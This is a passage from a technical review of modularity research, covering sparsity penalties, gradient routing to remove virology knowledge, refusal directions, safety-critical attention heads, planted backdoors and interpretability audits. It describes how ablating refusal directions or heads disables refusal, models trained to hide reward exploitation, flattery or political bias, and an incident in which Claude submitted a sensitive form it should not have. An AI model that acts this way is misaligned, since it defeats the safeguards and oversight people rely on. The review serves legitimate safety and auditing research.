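Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested this by varying how strongly training penalised weights. Their main network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at once. Apart from scaling, the loss was

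$$L_{\text{tasks}} + l \sum_i |w_i|^{\gamma}$$

where $l$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ its shape. After training, they silenced one weight at a time and measured the effect on each calculation. They then scored each layer by how far its weights' effects were concentrated on single calculations. With $\gamma = 1$, the median score for the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at $l=1$ and 0.883 at $l=5$. It was slightly lower, at 0.874, when they doubled the penalty again. The first layer stayed much less specialised, so the calculations continued to share their early processing.

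The shape of the penalty mattered too. Suppose a calculation can use either one connection with a weight of 1 or two connections with weights of 0.5:

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Penalty for one connection | Penalty for two connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A penalty with an exponent of 2 is lower when the work is spread across more weights. In the experiment, exponents of 0.5 and 1 gave small, specialised sets of weights, while an exponent of 2 gave larger and less specialised ones. Weight decay, which is standard in language-model training, acts much like a penalty with an exponent of 2, so ordinary training may even work slightly against compact modules.

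Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights most important to one calculation and silenced the others. The network could still do that calculation but did worse on the rest. Some of this selectivity may be built into the test, because each calculation has its own outputs and the researchers also silenced output weights. The scores for the hidden layers avoid that problem. A tiny two-block transformer gave similar results when they kept one calculation's weights. But they varied the sparsity penalty only in the MLP, so the evidence that sparsity causes modularity doesn't yet extend to transformers.

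### Rewarding clustered connections

A sparsity penalty doesn't specify where the divisions should be. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, fixed the divisions in advance. They sorted the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix into $k$ groups and measured the share of squared weight that stays within a group:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

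Training on $L$ therefore rewards connections within groups. For random weights and equal groups, $C$ is about $1/k$. An ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6 with two groups, even when an algorithm chose the groups, so about 40% of its squared weight crossed between them. With the extra term in the loss, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely clustered. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already shown that MLPs can be made more clustered with little loss of accuracy.

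Golechha and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles, dividing its MLP matrices into four groups. The model could make most of its correct predictions with only one or two groups switched on, while an ordinary fine-tuned copy often needed three or four. They interpret this as task specialisation, but it could also mean that the groups hold similar copies of the same abilities. Their image classifier gives clearer evidence of specialisation, because one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as reporting smaller circuits but no increase in specialisation. Béna and Goodman's finding that clustered wiring doesn't guarantee specialised function is also a reason for caution.

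Other penalties give neurons positions in an imaginary space. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which penalises long connections and swaps neurons to shorten them. In a transformer, the method can swap only neurons within the same head or whole heads within the same layer, because each head operates independently. The experiments used transformers with only two layers and no normalisation. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a penalty that places neurons with related functions close together. Activation patching showed that causal circuits became more concentrated, but single neurons were no more selective than before. Evidently, a group of neurons can become more like a module without its individual neurons becoming easier to interpret.

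### Making every layer predict

Self-repair is one of the main obstacles to finding modules, and Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to train it away. Ordinary training measures only the final prediction, so early layers can leave work to later ones and several layers can duplicate a function. Kerce computed a prediction after every layer and added its error to the loss:

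$$L = L_{N-1} + 0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-2}\frac{\ell+1}{N}\,L_\ell$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $L_\ell$ is the loss when the model predicts from layer $\ell$. The small transformer also had a frozen copy of each token's starting vector, separate from the information it gathered from context, and a gate that could turn each head down. A control model had the same design and training data but no per-layer losses.

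Kerce zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points:

| Task | Test cases | With per-layer losses | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the right capitalisation | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Resolving an ambiguous pronoun | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 |

The abstract reports effects 5 to 23 times larger than in the control. The 23 comes from the ambiguous pronouns, where removing the heads slightly improved the answers. With a standard deviation of 6.32 points and 50 cases, the standard error there is $6.32/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.9$ points. The average effect of 1.15 points is not clearly different from zero, and neither is the control's 0.05, so their ratio means little. The difference in spread is more convincing. The control's standard deviation was only 0.63 points, so individual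 predictions did depend more on these heads after per-layer training. The capitalisation result is also large, but it comes from only eight cases.

Larger ablation effects don't show that functions are separate. The same two heads affected both capitalisation and ambiguous pronouns. Larger effects may just mean that the model has fewer backup components, which makes it easier to detect which components are necessary but also makes the model easier to break.

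*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports that stricter separation increased validation loss in a related design. Preventing the attention channels from mixing raised the loss from 2.42 to 2.50. Preventing mixing in the MLP layers as well raised it to 2.62, about 8% above the original 2.42.

### Deciding which weights a text can change

All these methods leave training to decide what each part does. If developers know which ability they want to isolate, they can use labels to control where the model learns it. In ordinary training, an article about viruses can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, restricts this. The model processes the text as usual, but when the error signal travels back through a layer, training multiplies it by a mask $m$ that depends on the text:

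$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;\longrightarrow\; m(x) \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activation vector and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. If the mask is zero everywhere except in a chosen region, training on the text mostly changes the weights that feed that region.

Cloud and colleagues used this method on a 700-million-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts related to bioweapons (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two examples. Loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the bioweapons texts, compared with 0.03 on web text. The increase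 on the bioweapons texts was nearly as large (0.17) when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had come to store information about more than those tokens.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Once training on labelled text has built useful features in a region, the model also uses them on related unlabelled text. The features already reduce the error on that text, so there is less pressure to learn them elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

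Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version through Anthropic's fellowship programme, called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few heads and neurons in every block for the target subject and used these rules:

| Training text | Reserved weights during processing | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Reserved weights only |
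| Unlabelled | On | All weights |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The last rule prepares the model for this by making it practise without them.

The method masks the gradients of weights because the older approach, masking the gradients of activations, leaves some weights unprotected. In an MLP layer, the gradient for the output matrix $W_2$ is the error at the layer's output multiplied by the neurons' activations. The backward pass computes this gradient before it reaches a mask on the neurons, so a text about the target subject can still change the columns of $W_2$ that the mask is meant to protect.

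### Removing biology from a model

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given loss on general subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The method needed about 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

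The masked model was also slow to relearn the removed knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on biology, it needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million for the weakly filtered one. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training needed only 13 million. The masked model's resistance may be partly due to its being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages.

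Removing an ability from a model after training is still difficult. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested unlearning and localisation methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. It found none that could remove an ability on demand, resist attempts to restore it and also spare related skills.

When filtering misses an article, the model learns as much from it as from any other. To measure how masking handles such errors, Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of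 the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the sizes tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These tests measure prediction loss on Spanish or biology, not whether someone could use the model to do harm. Removal also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this limitation with filtering.

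### Several removable modules in one model

A developer might want to offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another. Roland and colleagues designed a method for this, called GRAM. Each MLP layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each restricted subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Text on a restricted subject always updates the module for that subject, but updates the shared weights only with some probability (0.5 in the main experiment). Ordinary text updates the shared weights, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without an active module.

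The results are given as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of ordinary training at which a model had the same loss. In a small test with children's stories, keeping the module for alien encounters gave that topic a ratio of 0.99. Stories about deadlines, whose module was off, scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen such stories. The same separation appeared whichever module was kept, so this is a double dissociation by design. Turning a module off still leaves the ratio far above zero because general language skills help with every topic.

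Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It roughly matched separately filtered models on both the subjects they kept and those they removed, using a fifth of the total training compute. An alternative that trained a base model without the restricted data and added a small LoRA adapter for each subject did the same. With accurate labels, GRAM therefore had little advantage over the adapters in removing a single subject. It did better when several subjects were on at once, because combining adapters generally lowered their performance.

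Missing labels made a larger difference. When only half the data had labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary. Absorption would explain the gap, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

### Why built-in experts are not automatically modules

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, and many large models use this design. Each layer adds up the weighted outputs of the $K$ experts that its router selects for a token:

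$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives expert $i$. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, describe each expert as a distinct and specialised unit. But the purpose of the design is to add capacity without adding much computation, and specialisation need not follow subjects that people recognise. Roland and colleagues point to earlier evidence that learned routers don't reliably separate domains.

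One likely reason is that the router works on one token at a time, and the token's identity is very prominent in the residual stream. When Kerce clustered the stream's activations in a small transformer, each cluster consisted mostly of one type of token, such as punctuation, function words or verbs. A router that groups similar vectors would tend to find the same clusters. Developers also usually train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts. This is harder when experts specialize by topic, because a batch of legal documents would overload a legal expert, whereas almost every text contains verbs and punctuation.

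An expert for verbs could still be a module for part of grammar, but removing it would be a poor way to remove knowledge of viruses. Designers can instead assign each expert a subject. DEMix (2022) gave each domain its own expert and used only that expert on the domain's text. With no shared core, every expert had to learn basic language from its own data, and Roland and colleagues found that this worked badly for rare subjects. MONET (2024) is meant to give each expert one clear role, but the model learns the assignments without labels.

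*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable "target" experts. The routers train on all text, but the target experts train only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text. On general text, the method also sets the target experts' router scores to $-\infty$ so that the model can't select them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then decay from lack of use. However, the attention layers, token vectors and shared experts stay frozen throughout, so deleting the target experts won't remove any hazardous knowledge already in those components.

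### How far the methods have scaled

Nobody has published evidence that any of these methods keeps functions separate in a frontier model. Roland and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, training GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between subjects the models kept and those they removed widened with size. But they trained only one model at each size from 2 billion parameters up, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to their training settings. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would preserve or erode the separation. Developers might be reluctant to add this much complexity to an expensive training run.

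Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse training ever to approach the efficiency of dense training, so they suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the translated directions influence the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues propose building a sparse counterpart only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as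 deception or refusal.

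## Components behind refusal and other safety-relevant behaviour

Gao and colleagues suggested building sparse models to study refusal and deception. Most researchers instead look for the components responsible for such behaviour in ordinary chat models. They have studied refusal the most, partly because a model either declines a harmful request or answers it, which makes refusals easy to count.

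### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} x(p)$$

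where $x(p)$ is the stream at one layer and token position on prompt $p$. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The direction is not specific to refusal, however. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed it from seven models, and all of them scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction they had trained to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged lowered the score only to 56.7, so some of the harm came from the way the original direction was calculated.

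Their method finds directions by gradient descent, and it found more than one. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, there were whole cones of directions that control refusal:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

The $b_i$ are orthogonal, and $N$ went up to five, though the directions became less reliable as $N$ grew. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee separate mechanisms, because removing one direction can weaken another in later layers as those layers react to the change. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose strength at every layer stays the same when the others are removed. They found several, each with a smaller effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, as expected if they belong to different mechanisms. But the search used the same target answers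 for every direction, so it may not have fully separated the mechanisms.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and one for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model can fail to refuse a request that it still represents as harmful, and a monitor that read only the refusal direction would miss that representation.

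Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal rate rose to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model mentioned the law or pointed out that it isn't human.

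Removing the directions gave a different picture. These are the shares of refusals of harmful requests that disappeared:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 single directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective single direction | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture probably works better because averaging over many topics cancels out what is specific to each one. Results from sparse autoencoders fit this explanation, because the 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features and each also had some of its own. The shared direction is a reasonable candidate for a module, but Joad and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the TruthfulQA results suggest that the direction isn't cleanly separable.

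### Scoring a head's part in refusal

A direction in the residual stream doesn't reveal which components write it. Several groups have looked for the attention heads responsible, using different scores.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) scores a head on a single harmful request by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the head active and with it disabled. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the head's output $o_h$ lies along the refusal direction $r$, using $|o_h \cdot r| / \lVert r \rVert$. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) uses the cosine similarity between the head's output and the refusal direction, which ignores the size of the output.

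These scores can rank the same heads very differently. Take a refusal direction of $(1, 0)$ and three heads:

| Head's output | Size along the refusal direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$ | 3 | 0.6 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(-3, 0)$ | 3 | −1 |

Huang and colleagues' score is the same for the top and bottom heads, although one writes towards refusal and the other against it. Cosine similarity ranks the middle head first, although that head writes very little. Both measures would miss an early head that detects a dangerous word but relies on later heads to write the refusal signal. Disabling heads one at a time can detect such a head, but it also gives a high score to any head whose removal changes the answer in some other way.

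### Why the studies disagree

In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, Zhou and colleagues found that disabling most heads made no noticeable difference to safety. But when they disabled the top-scoring head for each request, the share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64%. Huang and colleagues also reported that safety depends on a small subset of heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), by contrast, zeroing up to 20 of the top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, which had refused 39 to 50 of the 50 test prompts.

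Much of the conflict comes from what "disabling" means. Zhou and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the head still wrote to the stream but attended equally to every earlier token. In the other, its output shrank to almost nothing, which is close to zero ablation. With heads chosen for a whole dataset, the average increases in harmful answers were:

| How the heads were disabled | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
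|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all earlier tokens | 68 points | 63 points |
| Output close to zero | 2 points | 0 points |

The study best known for finding safety heads also found that removing their output had little effect. The two versions had few heads in common among their top tens.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly extract safety-relevant information from the prompt. But if that information were indispensable, removing a head's output should do damage too. A head with a scrambled attention pattern still produces output, which may disrupt later layers. It could therefore have a strong influence on refusal without being necessary for it. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is above 6. Deleting one head leaves 9, so the model still refuses. If scrambling that head's attention pattern makes it write −4 instead, the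 total is 5 and the model complies.

The same arithmetic explains why removing more heads can end refusal even if removing a few does not. In the example, refusal ends once four heads are gone. Huang and colleagues removed 50 heads in their main illustration and up to 200 in their tests, far more than *Attention Is Where You Attack* did, and they chose the heads separately for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues' results also depended on choosing heads separately for each request. When they did so, shrinking the heads' outputs raised harmful answers by 22 to 30 points.

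Self-repair could also hide a head's importance. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

Removing many heads can also damage a model so that it appears to refuse. With 200 heads removed, 46% of the Qwen model's answers began by apologising for not being sure what the user meant, compared with none when 50 were removed. Huang and colleagues interpret these apologies as confusion, not recovered safety.

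Another experiment switched off random heads during safety training to make refusal less dependent on particular heads. Afterwards, removing top-ranked heads did less harm, and the models resisted several known attacks better. Spreading refusal across many heads makes it more robust but harder to inspect, because there is no obvious part to examine.

### From a concept to a set of heads

Su and colleagues designed their method, SAMD, for any concept that can be expressed as a vector. The vector can come from a difference of averages or a sparse autoencoder. SAMD averages each head's cosine similarity with the vector over a set of examples, then selects the few heads with the highest averages. Su and colleagues call these heads a module, and they needed three to ten heads per concept.

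One study selected ten safety-related heads in each of three 7-billion-parameter chat models, from the Llama 2, Qwen and Gemma families. Interfering with these heads raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0–8% to 71–84%. However, the interference made the heads push against refusal instead of just removing them, so the result shows that the heads can influence refusal but not that refusal depends on them. Amplifying the heads in the Llama 2 model made it repeat the word "safety", which suggests that they affect the use of the word as well as the behaviour.

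The method's clearest result was for language, where reversing the output of five of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85% to under 2%. Results for other concepts were less selective. Reversing the heads for "San Francisco" led the model to list New York and London among the cities of California. Amplifying heads for reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, only from 84.6% to 85.4%. That gain is smaller than the standard error, which is roughly one point for about 1,300 questions. It is premature to call these sets of heads modules, because none of the tests measures how damaging each of two sets affects both of their functions.

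### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can track the refusal signal through those steps. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the residual stream and applied it at every token. In models with poor safety records, the classifier's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, whereas in well-aligned models it stayed high.

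Those last tokens are nearly the same in every response, so a change there must depend on information that attention brings from earlier positions. If the classifier's weights are $w$ and its constant is $b$, a head that adds $\Delta h$ to the stream gets the score

$$s = w^\top \Delta h + b$$

A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Removing some of them cut harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two of the vulnerable models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had answered about 32% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The number of heads removed is unclear. The abstract puts it at 3% of the suppressing heads, but the description of the experiment could also mean 3% of all heads.

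Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the heads later suppress. But they trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to recognise harm instead. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so the plateau may mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. The ablation is stronger evidence because it changed the model's answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may serve other tasks and that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve.

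Removing the heads could be a remedy, but according to the paper, existing software for running models doesn't readily allow it. As a more practical alternative, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 700 training examples, out of about 40,000, with the largest drop in the refusal score. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 5% and 3% in the two models, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set. The main comparison didn't include training on 700 random examples, so it doesn't establish how much the selection helped.

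### Planted backdoors and safety circuits

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a particular trigger activates. Backdoors suit component-level research because the experimenter knows what was planted and can check whether it is gone. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, planted three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then learned an on/off mask over the neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues had done for weights, to find a small set whose removal would end the behaviour and leave everything else intact. These are the results for Llama:

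| Planted behaviour | Neurons removed | Success of the trigger before | After | After, on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Producing harmful content | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Mislabelling news articles | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 30.1% |

Removing the refusal backdoor lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly, from 68.8% to 67.2%. But the method needs examples that contain the trigger, so it cannot discover unknown backdoors.

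Yu, Fu and colleagues also searched for a set of neurons that could produce the backdoor behaviour on its own. For the refusal backdoor, this set contained 1.7% of Llama's neurons. By their figures, the neurons shared by this set and the cleaned network also made up 1.7% of the total. Nearly all of the set was therefore still in the cleaned network, where the backdoor no longer worked, so the neurons necessary for the backdoor were mostly different from those sufficient for it. They instead interpret the small overlap as a sign that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. As with the missing-name task in GPT-2, a subgraph that can do a task in isolation is not necessarily how the full model does it.

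They used the same method on the models' ordinary safety training. Removing 3.03% of Llama's heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%, while its MMLU score fell by 5.5 points. Removing only neurons (0.32% of them) raised the rate to 96.1%, while removing only heads (8.89% of them) raised it to just 60.2%. In this model, at least, neurons may matter more to safety than the heads that researchers have searched for.

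A circuit of 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons gave no harmful answers by itself. This is weak evidence that the circuit contains the whole safety mechanism, since a network too damaged to write coherent text would also give none. Ruling this out requires knowing whether the circuit still answers harmless requests.

### Truthfulness and lying

Less of the evidence on dishonesty concerns individual components. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell and colleagues told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about whether statements were true. They traced the lying to five layers. By changing the activity of 46 attention heads in those layers, under 1% of the model's heads, they could make it answer honestly despite the instruction. A model that deceives without being told to might not use the same heads.

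The more recent graded experiments by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu are better controlled, but they test whether a model correctly judges statements as true or false, not whether it tells the truth. A model could judge a statement correctly and then report the opposite. Joad and colleagues cite Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in the residual stream for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can use this direction to influence the behaviour, but it does not show which components produce it.

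### Finding a part and repairing it

Knowing where a model stores a fact or behaviour seems useful for deciding where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for facts. Earlier researchers had used activation patching to locate facts in the middle MLP layers, and had designed methods that edit those layers to replace one fact with another. For many facts, Hase and colleagues measured how strongly patching linked the fact to each layer and how well editing that layer worked.

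The patching results were essentially unrelated to how well the edits worked. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the same layers were better for most facts, regardless of where patching had located each fact. Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The patching results helped to predict success in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

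One plausible reason is that components add their outputs to a shared stream. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit of "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". An edit that adds 6 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer whether it is made in that layer, an earlier one or a later one. The edit's success depends more on whether the edited layer can respond to the Colosseum without also responding to other landmarks. Patching shows where information passes in the original model, not whether a layer can make that distinction. The patching also relied on random noise, which Zhang and Nanda later found can exaggerate how concentrated a fact is.

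Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in a safety-trained Llama 2 model with those of the base model, which had no safety training. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the safety-trained model, even though disturbing a single attention head could make the safety-trained model unsafe. The heads matter to refusal, but safety training apparently worked mostly by changing other weights. A developer who wants to strengthen refusal therefore has little reason to start with the heads just because they have the highest importance scores.

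A repair therefore has to be tested separately. Yu, Fu and colleagues tested one by training Llama to be more helpful while leaving its safety circuit unchanged. The share of harmless responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench fell from 95.0% to 94.0%, but to 89.3% under ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen components would show whether the location of the circuit mattered or whether training fewer weights was enough.

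## What component-level inspection contributes to safety audits

Safety auditors look for faults in a model and usually leave the repairs to its developer. They can do much of the search without looking inside the model, by writing prompts and reading the answers. How much they would gain from knowing what the model's components do depends on what they want to find out.

### Four audit questions

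| What the auditor wants | What the auditor has to know about the internals |
|---|---|
| To explain one incident | Which parts influenced the model's action in that transcript |
| To detect a known kind of misbehaviour | One signal that reliably accompanies it |
| To find an unknown misbehaviour | Readable descriptions of many parts, possibly with gaps |
| To certify that there is none | Every part that could produce it, on any input the model might receive |

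Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incidents. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An investigator might ask whether the model mistook the website for part of a test. Answering that requires a map of the model's computation in only that run, and the investigator can check the answer by changing the suspected representation and rerunning the transcript. Even one such map can be hard to get, since Anthropic's attribution graphs were satisfying for only a minority of prompts.

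Detecting a known kind of misbehaviour takes less understanding. A direction in the residual stream that tracks harmful requests can trigger an alarm even if nobody knows which heads write it. But the auditor needs examples of the misbehaviour to find the direction and to measure how often it gives false alarms.

An auditor who doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for can't tell in advance which components will matter, so the map of the model has to describe many of them. The map can still have large gaps, because one real discovery makes the search worthwhile.

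Gaps matter far more for certification, because a fault could be in any part that the map leaves out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that the model has a hidden fault, and that a search will find the fault only if it lies in the share $c$ of the model that the map covers. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault is still

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

With $p = 10\%$, this is 5.3% when the map covers half the model, 1.1% when it covers 90% and 0.1% when it covers 99%. The real figures could be higher, because the formula assumes that a fault is as likely to lie in the mapped parts as in the rest. Removing less than 0.5% of Llama's neurons disabled most of a planted backdoor, so a map of 99% of the neurons could miss a backdoor completely. A backdoor also does nothing without its trigger, so a certificate has to cover untested inputs too.

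### Searching for planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know this objective, to test whether they could find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did.

Marks and colleagues used some tools that need access to the model's internals and some that don't. User persona sampling, which needs no such access, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something when it writes as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. Among the internal tools, SAEs proved useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of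 SAEs, which they think are best at finding things that nobody knew to look for. The useful internal evidence therefore came from feature readouts, not from heads or circuits.

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the Llama model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

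The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without inspecting the target model's internals. The best one had the target model continue raw text without the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The researchers also tried five internal tools, none of which identifies heads or circuits. Two of them steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. The others were SAEs, the logit lens (which reads an intermediate residual stream as if it were the final one) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect on the success rate depended on how the hidden behaviour had been trained in and how the model had learned to keep it secret:

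| Source of the hidden behaviour | Model learned from examples of keeping the secret | Training also penalised confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | About 0 | −3.8 points |

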